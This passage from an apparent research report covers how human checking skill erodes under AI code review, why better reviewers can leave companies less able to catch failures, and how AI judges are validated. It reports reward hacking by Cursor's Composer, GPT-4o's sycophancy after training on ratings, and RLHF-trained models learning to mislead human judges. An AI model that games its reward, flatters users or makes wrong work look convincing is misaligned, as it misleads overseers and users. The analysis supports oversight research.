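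The losses Casner and colleagues found are the more worrying ones for people who check AI, because recognising a failed instrument is much like recognising that an AI reviewer has approved something it should have rejected. Gan and Gan also cite older research in which unused skills decayed faster when they were cognitive or required accuracy than when they were physical. Checking code is a cognitive skill that requires accuracy.

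These studies are more suggestive of skill erosion than the Polish one, because the pilots had spent years with automation. But neither study tested the same pilots before they relied on automation, and neither assigned practice at random. Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the evidence from aviation and medicine does not isolate the link between a change in practice and a later change in unaided performance.

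### Learning with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who have not yet learned the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers had to learn Trio, a Python library for handling several jobs at once. The 52 participants in the main experiment, mostly junior software engineers, knew Python but had not used Trio. One group completed two coding tasks with an AI assistant, and the other completed them without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

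The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the group without AI scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. One plausible reason for the gap in scores is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

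How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns. People who let the AI write the code, relied on it more and more, or repeatedly had it fix their errors tended to score below 40 percent. Others asked questions about the code after the AI had written it, asked for explanations along with the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. These three groups averaged 65 percent or more. But each pattern covers only a few people, and they chose how to work, so the higher scores may only reflect that keener learners ask more questions.

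This experiment shows participants failing to learn a skill rather than losing one, since nobody knew Trio beforehand. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it also can't show whether the AI group would have caught up over the following months. Gan and Gan similarly describe the result as evidence about skill formation and not an estimate of long-term decline.

The less experienced doctors in Norway are an interesting contrast, because they used AI while still improving and showed no measurable harm. This could be because they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies first. *Ascertaining Learning* recommends this order for mathematics students, under the rule "construct before you delegate". It argues that calculators did little damage to mathematical understanding because students learned the basics first and because a calculator can do only part of the work. Generative AI can attempt nearly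 all of it, so the tool's own limits no longer force anyone to learn the rest. The Norwegian AI was more like a calculator in this respect, as it pointed at possible polyps but left the doctor to steer the camera. (The Norwegian result is also weak evidence of safety. These doctors should have been improving with experience anyway, and some did only a few examinations after the AI was gone.)

AI can also mislead people who are learning from it. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than those of students who saw no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching their accuracy. Tsim and colleagues treat this as mis-skilling, but lower accuracy with the explanation on the screen could equally be automation bias. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether the students kept making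 the same mistakes without the AI.

### From doing the work to checking it

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper contains no new data, and much of the research behind this claim concerns people who use AI for tasks such as writing an essay. They extend it to oversight on the grounds that the person who uses an AI agent often also oversees it. This is reasonable for a developer who runs her own agent, but less clearly so for someone who spends the day approving the work of other people's agents, or an AI reviewer's verdict on that work.

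If occasional help from AI can weaken people's ability to spot problems, a job that consists of accepting its verdicts might well weaken it further. The Polish and Norwegian doctors still performed every examination and searched the bowel themselves. An engineer who sees only "no problems found" gets much less practice. She may also get little useful feedback, because she rarely learns which faults she let through.

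But reviewing is also practice. An engineer who reads code carefully every day may stay good at reading it even if she becomes slow at writing it. Casner and colleagues suggested something similar about pilots, whose cognitive skills seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. Reviewers might keep much of their skill if they work out what each change does and predict where it could fail, but probably not if they only skim the AI's summary.

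Losing a skill does little harm where a quick test can show whether the work is correct, as with the sorting routine, but the billing rules allow no such test. Colonoscopy also supports only limited conclusions about code review, because the two involve different kinds of checking. A doctor who searches the screen less thoroughly may miss a polyp that was in plain view, but an engineer can study every line of a billing change and still miss the fault because she does not know the rule it breaks.

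Shen and Tamkin's result applies better to code review, even though their participants were writing code. Their quiz tested whether people could read code, understand the concepts behind it and find faults, which is most of what a code reviewer does. If newcomers learn by handing the work to AI, it is reasonable to expect them to be weaker reviewers at first. The experiment cannot show how long the weakness would last.

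A company cannot find out by asking its reviewers whether relying on AI has made them worse at checking it. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people became worse at detecting AI errors as they relied on AI more, while their confidence stayed the same. They also cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95 percent overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. An engineer who feels sure she could still catch a double charge without the AI reviewer may be right, but her confidence is poor evidence that she could.

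A direct test would first measure how well experienced reviewers find known faults in a set of changes without AI. Researchers would then randomly assign some of them to work with an AI reviewer for several months and the rest to work without one, and test both groups again without AI on new changes of similar difficulty. The AI group could take a further test after a week or two of reviewing without it. If they recovered almost at once, they had probably fallen into a habit of looking less hard, but if they needed months of practice, they had probably lost some skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for similar randomised trials in colonoscopy, and Gan and Gan propose following people's work records alongside repeated tests of what they can detect.

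Even a good result would apply only to people who learned the work before it was automated, like Bainbridge's former manual operators. A company could find that its senior engineers had lost no skill and still have a problem when they retire, because their replacements may have learned mostly by delegating to AI.

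## Why can a better AI reviewer leave people less able to check?

A company could prevent much of this loss by paying its engineers to practise, but the better its AI reviewer gets, the less the company gains from that practice. While the reviewer works, a skilled engineer catches only a few faults that an unskilled one would miss, and her practice costs as much as before. A company that sensibly weighs this cost against the benefit may let its engineers' skills decline, and then have nobody who can check the work when the reviewer fails. Gan and Gan turn this argument into a mathematical model. Mitchell and colleagues describe a different process, in which developers train AI on people's approvals and the AI learns to produce work that people approve easily. Nobody has observed either process from start to finish, though there is evidence for some of the steps.

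### Measuring skill

The share of faults a person catches is a poor measure of skill by itself, because it ignores false alarms. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, therefore combines the hit rate (the share of faulty work someone rejects) with the false-alarm rate (the share of sound work they reject). The result is the sensitivity index d′, pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

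Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0, and 5 percent lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so z(5%) is −1.645. An engineer who catches half the faults and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound changes has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Someone who guesses rejects faulty and sound changes equally often, so their d′ is 0.

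The index measures skill separately from strictness. If this engineer starts rejecting anything slightly odd and her false-alarm rate rises to 20 percent, she will catch about 79 percent of the faults with the same d′. If she becomes so lenient that she rejects only 1 percent of sound changes, she will catch about 25 percent. Her hit rate changes a lot, but she is still equally good at telling faulty code from sound code.

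Gan and Gan treat the person and the automated checker (the AI reviewer, in the billing example) as independent sources of evidence about one particular kind of error, so their d′ squared values add. In one example, people working alone detect 50 percent of the errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ squared of about 2.71. People without the specialist training would have a d′ squared of 0.25, and skill adds the other 2.46. The AI reviewer contributes 6.25. The total is 8.96, which gives a d′ of 2.993, and the person and the AI reviewer together detect 91.1 percent of the errors.

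### Why the return on skill falls

Each additional unit of evidence usually helps less than the one before. The table shows how much detection improves when people gain one unit of d′ squared through skill, calculated from the formula with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The three reviewers come from Gan and Gan's illustration.

| AI reviewer (its own d′ squared) | Detection without human skill | With one unit of skill | Gain in percentage points |
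|---|---|---|---|
| Not working (0) | 12.6% | 29.9% | about 17 |
| Weakest (2.25) | 47.5% | 58.9% | about 11 |
| Middle (6.25) | 81.7% | 86.3% | about 5 |
| Strongest (16) | 99.15% | 99.39% | about 0.2 |

The same unit of human skill adds about 11 points alongside the weakest AI reviewer and a quarter of a point alongside the strongest. It adds 17 points when no reviewer is working, but the company gets that benefit only during a failure. If the company pays for practice only until another hour isn't worth the cost, it will pay for fewer hours when it has a better reviewer.

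Gan and Gan simulate three companies that differ only in how good their AI reviewer is. People's skill fades by 15 percent per period. A company can replace the lost skill through training or by having people do some routine work by hand, which is slower than using the AI. The AI reviewer is unavailable 20 percent of the time, mostly in long stretches. Each company foresees the loss of skill, bears all the harm from missed errors, and minimizes its total expected cost. The figures below cover failures that come after the reviewer has worked for a long time.

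| | Weakest reviewer | Middle reviewer | Strongest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill (in d′ squared) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the reviewer works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

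Replacing the weakest AI reviewer with the strongest raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent in normal operation but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 percent at the start of a failure. People with no specialist training would detect 12.6 percent. These figures come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they show that a large reversal is possible but not how large it would be in a real company.

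The 53-point gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods because the companies start rebuilding skill immediately. The simulation doesn't specify how long a period lasts, so it doesn't show whether this is fast enough. If a period lasts a month, the subscription company would spend most of a year releasing more faulty changes than necessary.

Other economists blame this kind of outcome on short-sighted or selfish decisions. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on how companies lose expertise through AI, summarises Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap", in which workers end up worse off over their lifetimes with AI than without it. The trap arises when the decision-maker looks less far ahead than the worker, or when the company ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. Such incentives also worsen the outcome in Gan and Gan's simulation. If the company with the middle reviewer bears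 only 30 percent of the harm, its detection at the start of a failure falls from 50 to 23 percent. But the 21.5 percent in the table comes from a company that counts every loss, so making companies fully liable for missed errors would not be enough to preserve the skill.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

If a company accepts this and retrains its engineers only after the AI reviewer fails, their remaining skill will keep fading until the training takes effect.

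Suppose the company loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and training that starts when the reviewer fails takes four periods to help. The engineers then have to check work without any new skill for four periods, starting with the one in which the reviewer fails. If they start with exactly the skill they need, they have 90 percent of it after one period, 81 percent after two and 72.9 percent after three. To have enough in the fourth period, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill they need.

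Suppose the company wants its engineers to catch at least half of the faults throughout, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If they could catch exactly half when the reviewer failed, they would catch only about 41 percent by the fourth period. To keep catching at least half, they would need to catch about 60 percent at the start. A longer delay raises the requirement quickly. If new training took eight periods to take effect, the company would need to start with more than twice the skill it wants to end up with. A long delay is a particular worry if new engineers have learned mostly by delegating to AI, since they will presumably take longer to train.

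The reserve can be smaller if people already in training will finish in time, if checking by hand during the failure maintains the engineers' skill, or if someone repairs the reviewer sooner. The company could also delay releases until the reviewer works again, and then it may not need a reserve. That is sensible for most billing changes, but it requires the company to know that the reviewer has failed, as the simulated companies always do. If the reviewer stops recognising double charges and nobody notices, an engineer will keep seeing approvals and may find even fewer faults than the simulation suggests, because she has no reason to look harder.

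### A low average and a guaranteed minimum

The company with the strongest reviewer still does best on average. Gan and Gan calculate that over a long run of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the company with the weakest reviewer misses 15.0 percent. If 1,000 errors arrive evenly over time, the first company misses 88 and the second misses 150. But of the 200 errors that arrive while the reviewer is down, the first company misses about 83 and the second about 46.

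A company that minimises its expected loss weights the harm from each failure by its probability. If the AI reviewer becomes half as likely to fail, the company gives those failures half the weight and keeps less human checking skill, even though each failure is as harmful as before. A guaranteed minimum, such as people detecting half of all errors whenever the reviewer is down, applies however rarely that happens. The company can also set this minimum without estimating the chance of a rare failure, which it can seldom learn from its own records.

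When an AI reviewer's failures come in long stretches, the first unit of human checking skill is worth more than twice as much to a company whose reviewer has already failed as to one whose reviewer is working, because the first company will probably spend more time without a working reviewer. A company therefore has the most reason to train people after a failure has begun, which is too late to catch the first errors.

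The minimum need not be expensive. In the simulation, requiring 50 percent detection adds nothing to the costs of the companies with the two weaker reviewers, which already keep enough skill. It raises the cost of the company with the strongest reviewer by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, which is still less than the 1.203 that the company with the middle reviewer pays. If real costs are similar, the company should buy the better reviewer and spend part of the savings on practice. A low average may be good enough for billing errors that the company can refund later, but a minimum makes more sense where one missed error could do permanent harm.

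Accepting more false alarms also helps. If the company with the strongest reviewer lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent during a failure, its detection rate at the start rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any extra skill. However, a fifth of its sound changes would then wait for a second look.

### When the result fails

The argument depends on human skill and the AI reviewer being substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. But they can also be complements. Suppose the AI reviewer listed every customer whose bill a change would alter. An engineer would need to know the pricing rules to spot a wrong charge in that list, so the tool would make that knowledge more valuable. A company could tell which case applies by checking whether the tool adds more to d′ squared for skilled people than for unskilled people.

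The argument also applies to one kind of error at a time. If the AI reviewer gets better at finding coding mistakes but still has no information about the finance department's unwritten refund rule, the engineer's knowledge of that rule is as useful as before. She could still forget the rule unintentionally, because she reads fewer changes and comes across it less often.

Training may replace the practice that AI takes away. Engineers could diagnose old faults or review prepared examples without doing all the routine work themselves. Gan and Gan note that in medicine, simulation with deliberate practice has taught some specific skills better than ordinary clinical training. It is still unclear whether exercises can reproduce the variety of real cases. To find out, Gan and Gan suggest introducing a checking tool to teams in a random order and, separately, randomly assigning some teams to training.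 If trained teams could still find faults as well without the tool, and the training cost was modest, the decline in people's ability to check without AI would be avoidable.

A limit on false alarms can reverse the result, but only when detection is low and the false-alarm rate is below about 2.28 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, people need strong evidence before they reject anything. Raising total d′ squared from 0.5 to 1.5 then increases detection by about 8 percentage points, and raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 adds about 9. In this range, a slightly better AI reviewer makes human skill more valuable, because the two together can reach a threshold that neither reaches alone.

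This exception probably doesn't help the subscription company much. The company may well want a false-alarm rate below 2 percent, since most of its changes are sound. But Gan and Gan prove that skill and the reviewer are still substitutes if the working reviewer detects at least half of the errors with only the evidence available to untrained people. The reviewer in the billing example catches 90 percent.

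### If skill matters only when the AI fails

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) instead assumes that the worker is less productive than the AI, so involving her while the AI is working only lowers output. When the AI fails, she does the task alone and output depends entirely on her skill. The company keeps her involved only so that she will be more useful if the AI fails later.

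In Singh and colleagues' model, human skill is worth nothing to the company until the AI fails. The company therefore invests less in skill if the AI fails less often, but invests as much as before if the AI only produces better work when it functions. In Gan and Gan's model, the person also catches errors while the AI reviewer is working, so skill declines even though failures stay equally common. Their model seems closer to an engineer who reads each change and sometimes finds what the reviewer missed, while Singh and colleagues' fits one who just approves the reviewer's verdicts and takes over during an outage.

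Singh and colleagues also calculate how much work a person must do to keep her skill steady. In their model people lose skill when the AI does the work, and they learn by staying involved, provided the AI sometimes fails and leaves them to manage without it. The two effects balance when the share of work that goes through the person is

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of erosion. With the values used in their figures (0.5 for φ and 0.3 for γ), she must be involved in about 55 percent of the work if the AI fails half the time, 86 percent if it fails one time in ten, and 98 percent if it fails one time in a hundred. As failures become rarer, preserving her skill takes more of her time just as the company has less reason to pay for it.

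*The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on preserving human skill through liability rules, applies this formula to radiology and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the machine. This figure is calculated from the model, and no one has measured it in radiologists. It also depends on people learning more from a failure than from checking correct output. The paper finds that the effect disappears only if people learn equally well from both, but the required share should rise less steeply if engineers learn a good deal from reading sound code.

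The job market could offset some of this. Singh and colleagues find that when workers can move between two companies that pay the same wages, the companies may compete by offering jobs that build skill. They then involve workers more as AI becomes more capable, mainly workers whose skill is already close to the AI's. But a company loses part of its investment when a trained worker leaves, so if workers care little about building skill, it invests less than it would if they could not leave. Less skilled engineers might therefore get little practice either way.

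Effort can decline for a similar reason, even in people who keep their skill. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) examines people who label data with an AI assistant and could submit its answers unread. Suppose a careful worker catches 60 percent of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, she raises accuracy from 90 to 96 percent. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, she raises accuracy only from 99 to 99.6 percent, so her employer would have to pay ten times as much per point of accuracy to give her the same reward for the same effort. The paper proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people's effort above zero grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

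### When approvals train the AI

The AI's errors may also become harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that begins with a person who has approved agents' requests all day and is no longer reading them closely. This tired reviewer accepts a weak plan because it sounds fluent, when an alert reviewer might have rejected it. If the developer counts approvals as successes when training the next version, the AI can learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals is weaker evidence that the work was sound. This can happen without the developer intending it, as long as reviewers approve some work that is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and their paper argues for it without testing it.

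There is good evidence that people's reactions become training signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and can release a new version about five hours later. In one comparison, this increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

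The model also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed and corrected both problems. Neither involved tired users, but they show that a model can learn to exploit gaps in its reward that its developers did not foresee.

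Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a better check on the model than a simulated test, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving. This is convincing for faults that users notice. But a double charge that nobody notices could still earn the model a reward, and it would not change a project's revert rate. Users' reactions are therefore least informative about the errors that an inattentive reviewer would miss.

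There is also evidence that training on approval can make a model more pleasing without making it better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which it believes probably amplified the problem. In pre-release tests, users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' reactions and began withdrawing it three days later. Because similar ratings had helped to train and test the model, the test was unlikely to reveal the ratings' flaws. The experts' judgement was the better warning, but a company may stop paying for such judgement when its automatic measures look good.

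The closest evidence about checking code comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models to produce answers people rate highly. After this training, people who judged the models' programs were wrong 45.7 percent of the time, up from 31.3 percent before it. The models' incorrect answers had become more convincing, although the models were no better at the task. When models trained on a more accurate reward were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The judges' d′ would fall even though they had lost no skill, because the faulty programs had come to look more like sound ones.

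The links that involve fatigue have much weaker support. Developers describe approving requests without paying much attention, but the OpenAI and Cursor accounts do not show that tired people's approvals trained a model to behave worse. There is also no direct evidence that the resulting work makes reviewers more tired or less skilled, which would complete the loop. Researchers could test the first claim by training one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from the same people at the end of a long shift, then comparing how many faults fresh reviewers miss in each copy's work.

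Developers could weaken the loop without waiting for such a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing before training on those approvals, and watching whether an agent's style changes as its users show signs of fatigue. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. Human fatigue would then distort the training less, but the training's quality would depend on whether the AI reviewer's verdicts are right.

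## What can an AI reviewer be tested against?

A company can test its AI reviewer by giving it work whose correct verdict is known and counting how often the reviewer reaches that verdict. A reliable reference verdict is hard to find. It can come from a person's judgement, from a software test or later event, or from a proof that a computer has checked. People and software tests are both wrong fairly often, and when they are, an AI reviewer that gives the right verdict is scored as wrong. Proofs are far more reliable, but they can only settle questions that someone has stated exactly.

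### Human grades

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks and compare them with their own judgement. A developer starts with a task for a language model, such as writing product descriptions, and a batch of the model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria for a good output, and the developer edits, deletes or adds to them. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. These are either short Python programs, which suit criteria such as a word limit, or instructions for an AI reviewer, which suit vaguer criteria such as a positive tone.

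EvalGen runs every candidate check on all the outputs while the developer grades some of those outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, it keeps the check that best matches these grades, as long as it doesn't reject too many good outputs. It then shows the developer what share of the bad outputs the chosen checks catch and what share of the good ones they reject.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool, on two tasks. Two of the researchers graded all 184 outputs to supply the reference answers. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73 percent of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49 percent, and both tools wrongly rejected 39 percent of the good ones. On a task that extracted information from doctors' calls, both tools caught only 33 percent of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the good ones. EvalGen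 needed only 16 grades per task. But the researchers wrote its criteria and had read every output, so a developer new to the task would probably do worse.

Nine experienced developers tried the tool on a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, they gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. A common reason for the low scores was that people needed criteria to grade the outputs but were still working out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the result criteria drift.

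Five of the nine participants changed their criteria. They added new ones when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted ones they already had. Two of them first rejected any output with an entry that was not a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entries were. One participant gave some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Participants also meant different things by the same words. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one participant wanted "#Nike" ignored while another wanted it listed as "Nike". Both got the same check, which looked for the hash sign and so suited only the second.

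Graders' criteria sometimes drift because they are learning, and sometimes because they are lowering their standards to fit what the model produces. Either way, a test that treats all their grades as one standard becomes unreliable. If the engineer at the subscription company realises at the thirtieth billing change that a refund in the wrong currency is a fault, her first 29 grades follow a different rule from the rest. An AI reviewer that applied her new rule perfectly would disagree with some of those 29. The obvious remedy is to regrade the early changes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because graders keep facing new questions as they see new outputs, but their study sessions lasted only about an hour and can't show whether drift slows down after a few weeks.

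Even a settled standard may allow more than one right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that the usual procedure reduces several human ratings of each item to one correct label. A rater who thinks a comment could reasonably be called either "toxic" or "not toxic" still has to choose one. People and AI reviewers may break such ties differently, which partly determines how often they agree. Among five commercial models rating comments for toxicity, the usual procedure picked one that performed 34 percent worse than the model the researchers chose after allowing for these ties. They suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable.

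An AI reviewer can also agree with people about which work is better and still be far too strict or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay graders, found that two models whose scores tracked human scores equally well could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Comparing a model's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to correct most of the error that this method can correct. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them more stable but no more accurate. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model could shift scores by up to 13 percent of the scale, so a company has to repeat the test when the provider changes the model. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in the study.

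Clearer written criteria help with this, if people write them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved AI reviewers' accuracy by 27 percent on average. The model-written criteria gave too much weight to format and length and too little to whether a task was feasible or safe. *RubricCraft* (2026) tests a set of criteria by counting the bad answers it passes and the good answers it fails.

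But an AI reviewer may not follow the criteria it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations and left the conversations and answers unchanged. The verdicts should have reversed too, but they did so in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers written by one model and 32.2 percent for answers written by another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. Even so, this reviewer's agreement with people on the original criterion would be weak evidence that it was applying that criterion.

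### What agreement can hide

Suppose the engineer has settled on her criteria and gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 changes. An AI reviewer is right on 95 of them, and its errors are independent of hers. Both are right in 76 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.80) and both are wrong in 1 percent (0.05 × 0.20), so they agree only 77 percent of the time. A less accurate reviewer that copied all her verdicts, including her mistakes, would agree with her every time.

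The table shows these two reviewers and two others that also agree with her on 77 of the 100 changes.

| AI reviewer | Right when she is right (of 80) | Right when she is wrong (of 20) | Accuracy | Agreement with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of hers | 76 | 19 | 95% | 77% |
| Copies all her errors | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Best possible at 77% agreement | 77 | 20 | 97% | 77% |
| Worst possible at 77% agreement | 57 | 0 | 57% | 77% |

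If the company knows only that the engineer is right 80 percent of the time and that the reviewer agrees with her 77 percent of the time, the reviewer's accuracy could be anywhere from 57 to 97 percent. If the company chose its AI reviewer by highest agreement, it would buy one that copies the engineer's judgments, including her mistakes.

The company can recover a lot by having a second expert look closely at the disagreements. With the independent reviewer, the expert would find that the AI was right in 19 of the 23 disagreements. But this check would miss the cases where both were wrong. With the copy, there are no disagreements to look at, so 20 errors remain.

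Researchers often correct agreement for what chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two validators would agree if their errors were independent, which is 77 percent in the first row of the table. That reviewer therefore scores 0. The copy and the engineer are each 80 percent accurate, so they would agree 68 percent of the time if their errors were independent. They agree on everything, so the copy scores 1. Goel and colleagues refine this for questions with several possible answers, so that two models that make different mistakes no longer count as agreeing. The company can use either version to check whether its reviewer shares the engineer's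 errors. But to calculate the expected agreement, it has to know how accurate the reviewer and the engineer each are, and for that it needs some verdicts it can already trust.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 seems to avoid this circle. It needs several validators to judge the same items. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as provisionally correct and uses those verdicts to estimate each validator's error rate. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to validators who seem more accurate, and re-estimates the error rates from them. It repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing.

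A simple case shows why agreement alone can reveal accuracy. The validators in it give yes-or-no verdicts, do better than chance and are equally accurate on sound and faulty work. A validator's edge is its accuracy minus its error rate. The AI reviewer is right 95% of the time, so its edge is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. The engineer is right 80% of the time and has an edge of 0.6. If their errors are independent, the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their edges. Here they agree on 77% of cases and disagree on 23%, and the difference of 0.54 equals 0.9 × 0.6.

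Suppose a colleague who is right 70 percent of the time, and so has an edge of 0.4, also reviews the changes. The company measures a margin of 0.54 between the AI reviewer and the engineer, 0.36 between the AI reviewer and the colleague, and 0.24 between the engineer and the colleague. These three margins are enough to solve for the three unknown edges. The AI reviewer's edge is the square root of 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24, which is 0.9, so the company can work out that the reviewer is 95 percent accurate without knowing the correct verdict on any change.

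The calculation fails when validators share errors. Suppose the company instead uses the engineer and two AI reviewers that make exactly the same mistakes, and all three are right 80 percent of the time. The two AI reviewers always agree, so the margin between them is 1, and each has a margin of 0.36 with the engineer. The same formula now gives the AI reviewers an edge of 1, which implies perfect accuracy, and the engineer an edge of 0.36, which implies only 68 percent accuracy. Any method that estimates accuracy from agreement, including Dawid and Skene's, faces this problem, because validators who make the same mistake agree just as they would if they were both right.

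*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models can't safely be assumed to be independent, because they share training text, benchmarks and training methods. Without that assumption, agreement data can only narrow a model's accuracy to a range. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) similarly includes the correlations between reviewers as further unknowns in its equations. Agreement between reviewers can't prove that they are reliable, but enough disagreement can prove that at least one isn't. If two AI reviewers never agree on yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right each time, so they can't both be right more than half the time.

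Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested Dawid and Skene's method on nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, a simple majority of the nine models was right 72 percent of the time. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. Across the datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and other weighted votes closed at most 11 percent of this gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models that agreed would almost certainly have been right. The sample deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of the models' "errors" are opinions that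 many of the 100 people shared.

### How alike the errors of AI models are

Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models.

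This distorts any test that uses a strong model's answers as the reference. Kim and colleagues found that such a test overrates models weaker than the reference model, because it marks shared mistakes as correct, and underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when the reference is mistaken. Goel and colleagues found a related bias in models that used their own knowledge to grade free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged a small model from its own family to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41). All nine grading models favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

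Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar errors. They call this trend worrying because people will rely on AI review most when models are too capable for people to find their mistakes. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models that are now old.

A newer paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), also found that models tend to make errors on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies helped little, because across six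 leading models, errors were about as similar between companies (0.42) as within Google's Gemini family (0.40). The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs.

Wrong reference answers could explain part of the similarity. When a reference answer is wrong, every reviewer that gets the item right is marked wrong, so they all appear to fail together. If 5 percent of the reference answers were wrong, and each model made independent mistakes on another 3 percent or so, each would seem to err on 8 percent of the pairs, and the correlation between their errors would be about 0.56. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10 percent of the reference answers for ten less accurate reviewers and found that it made little difference, but those reviewers were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs.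 For very accurate reviewers, a few wrong reference answers can account for a large share of the apparent errors. Nobody has shown that this dataset has that many wrong answers, so the models probably do share many real mistakes, but 0.56 may be too high.

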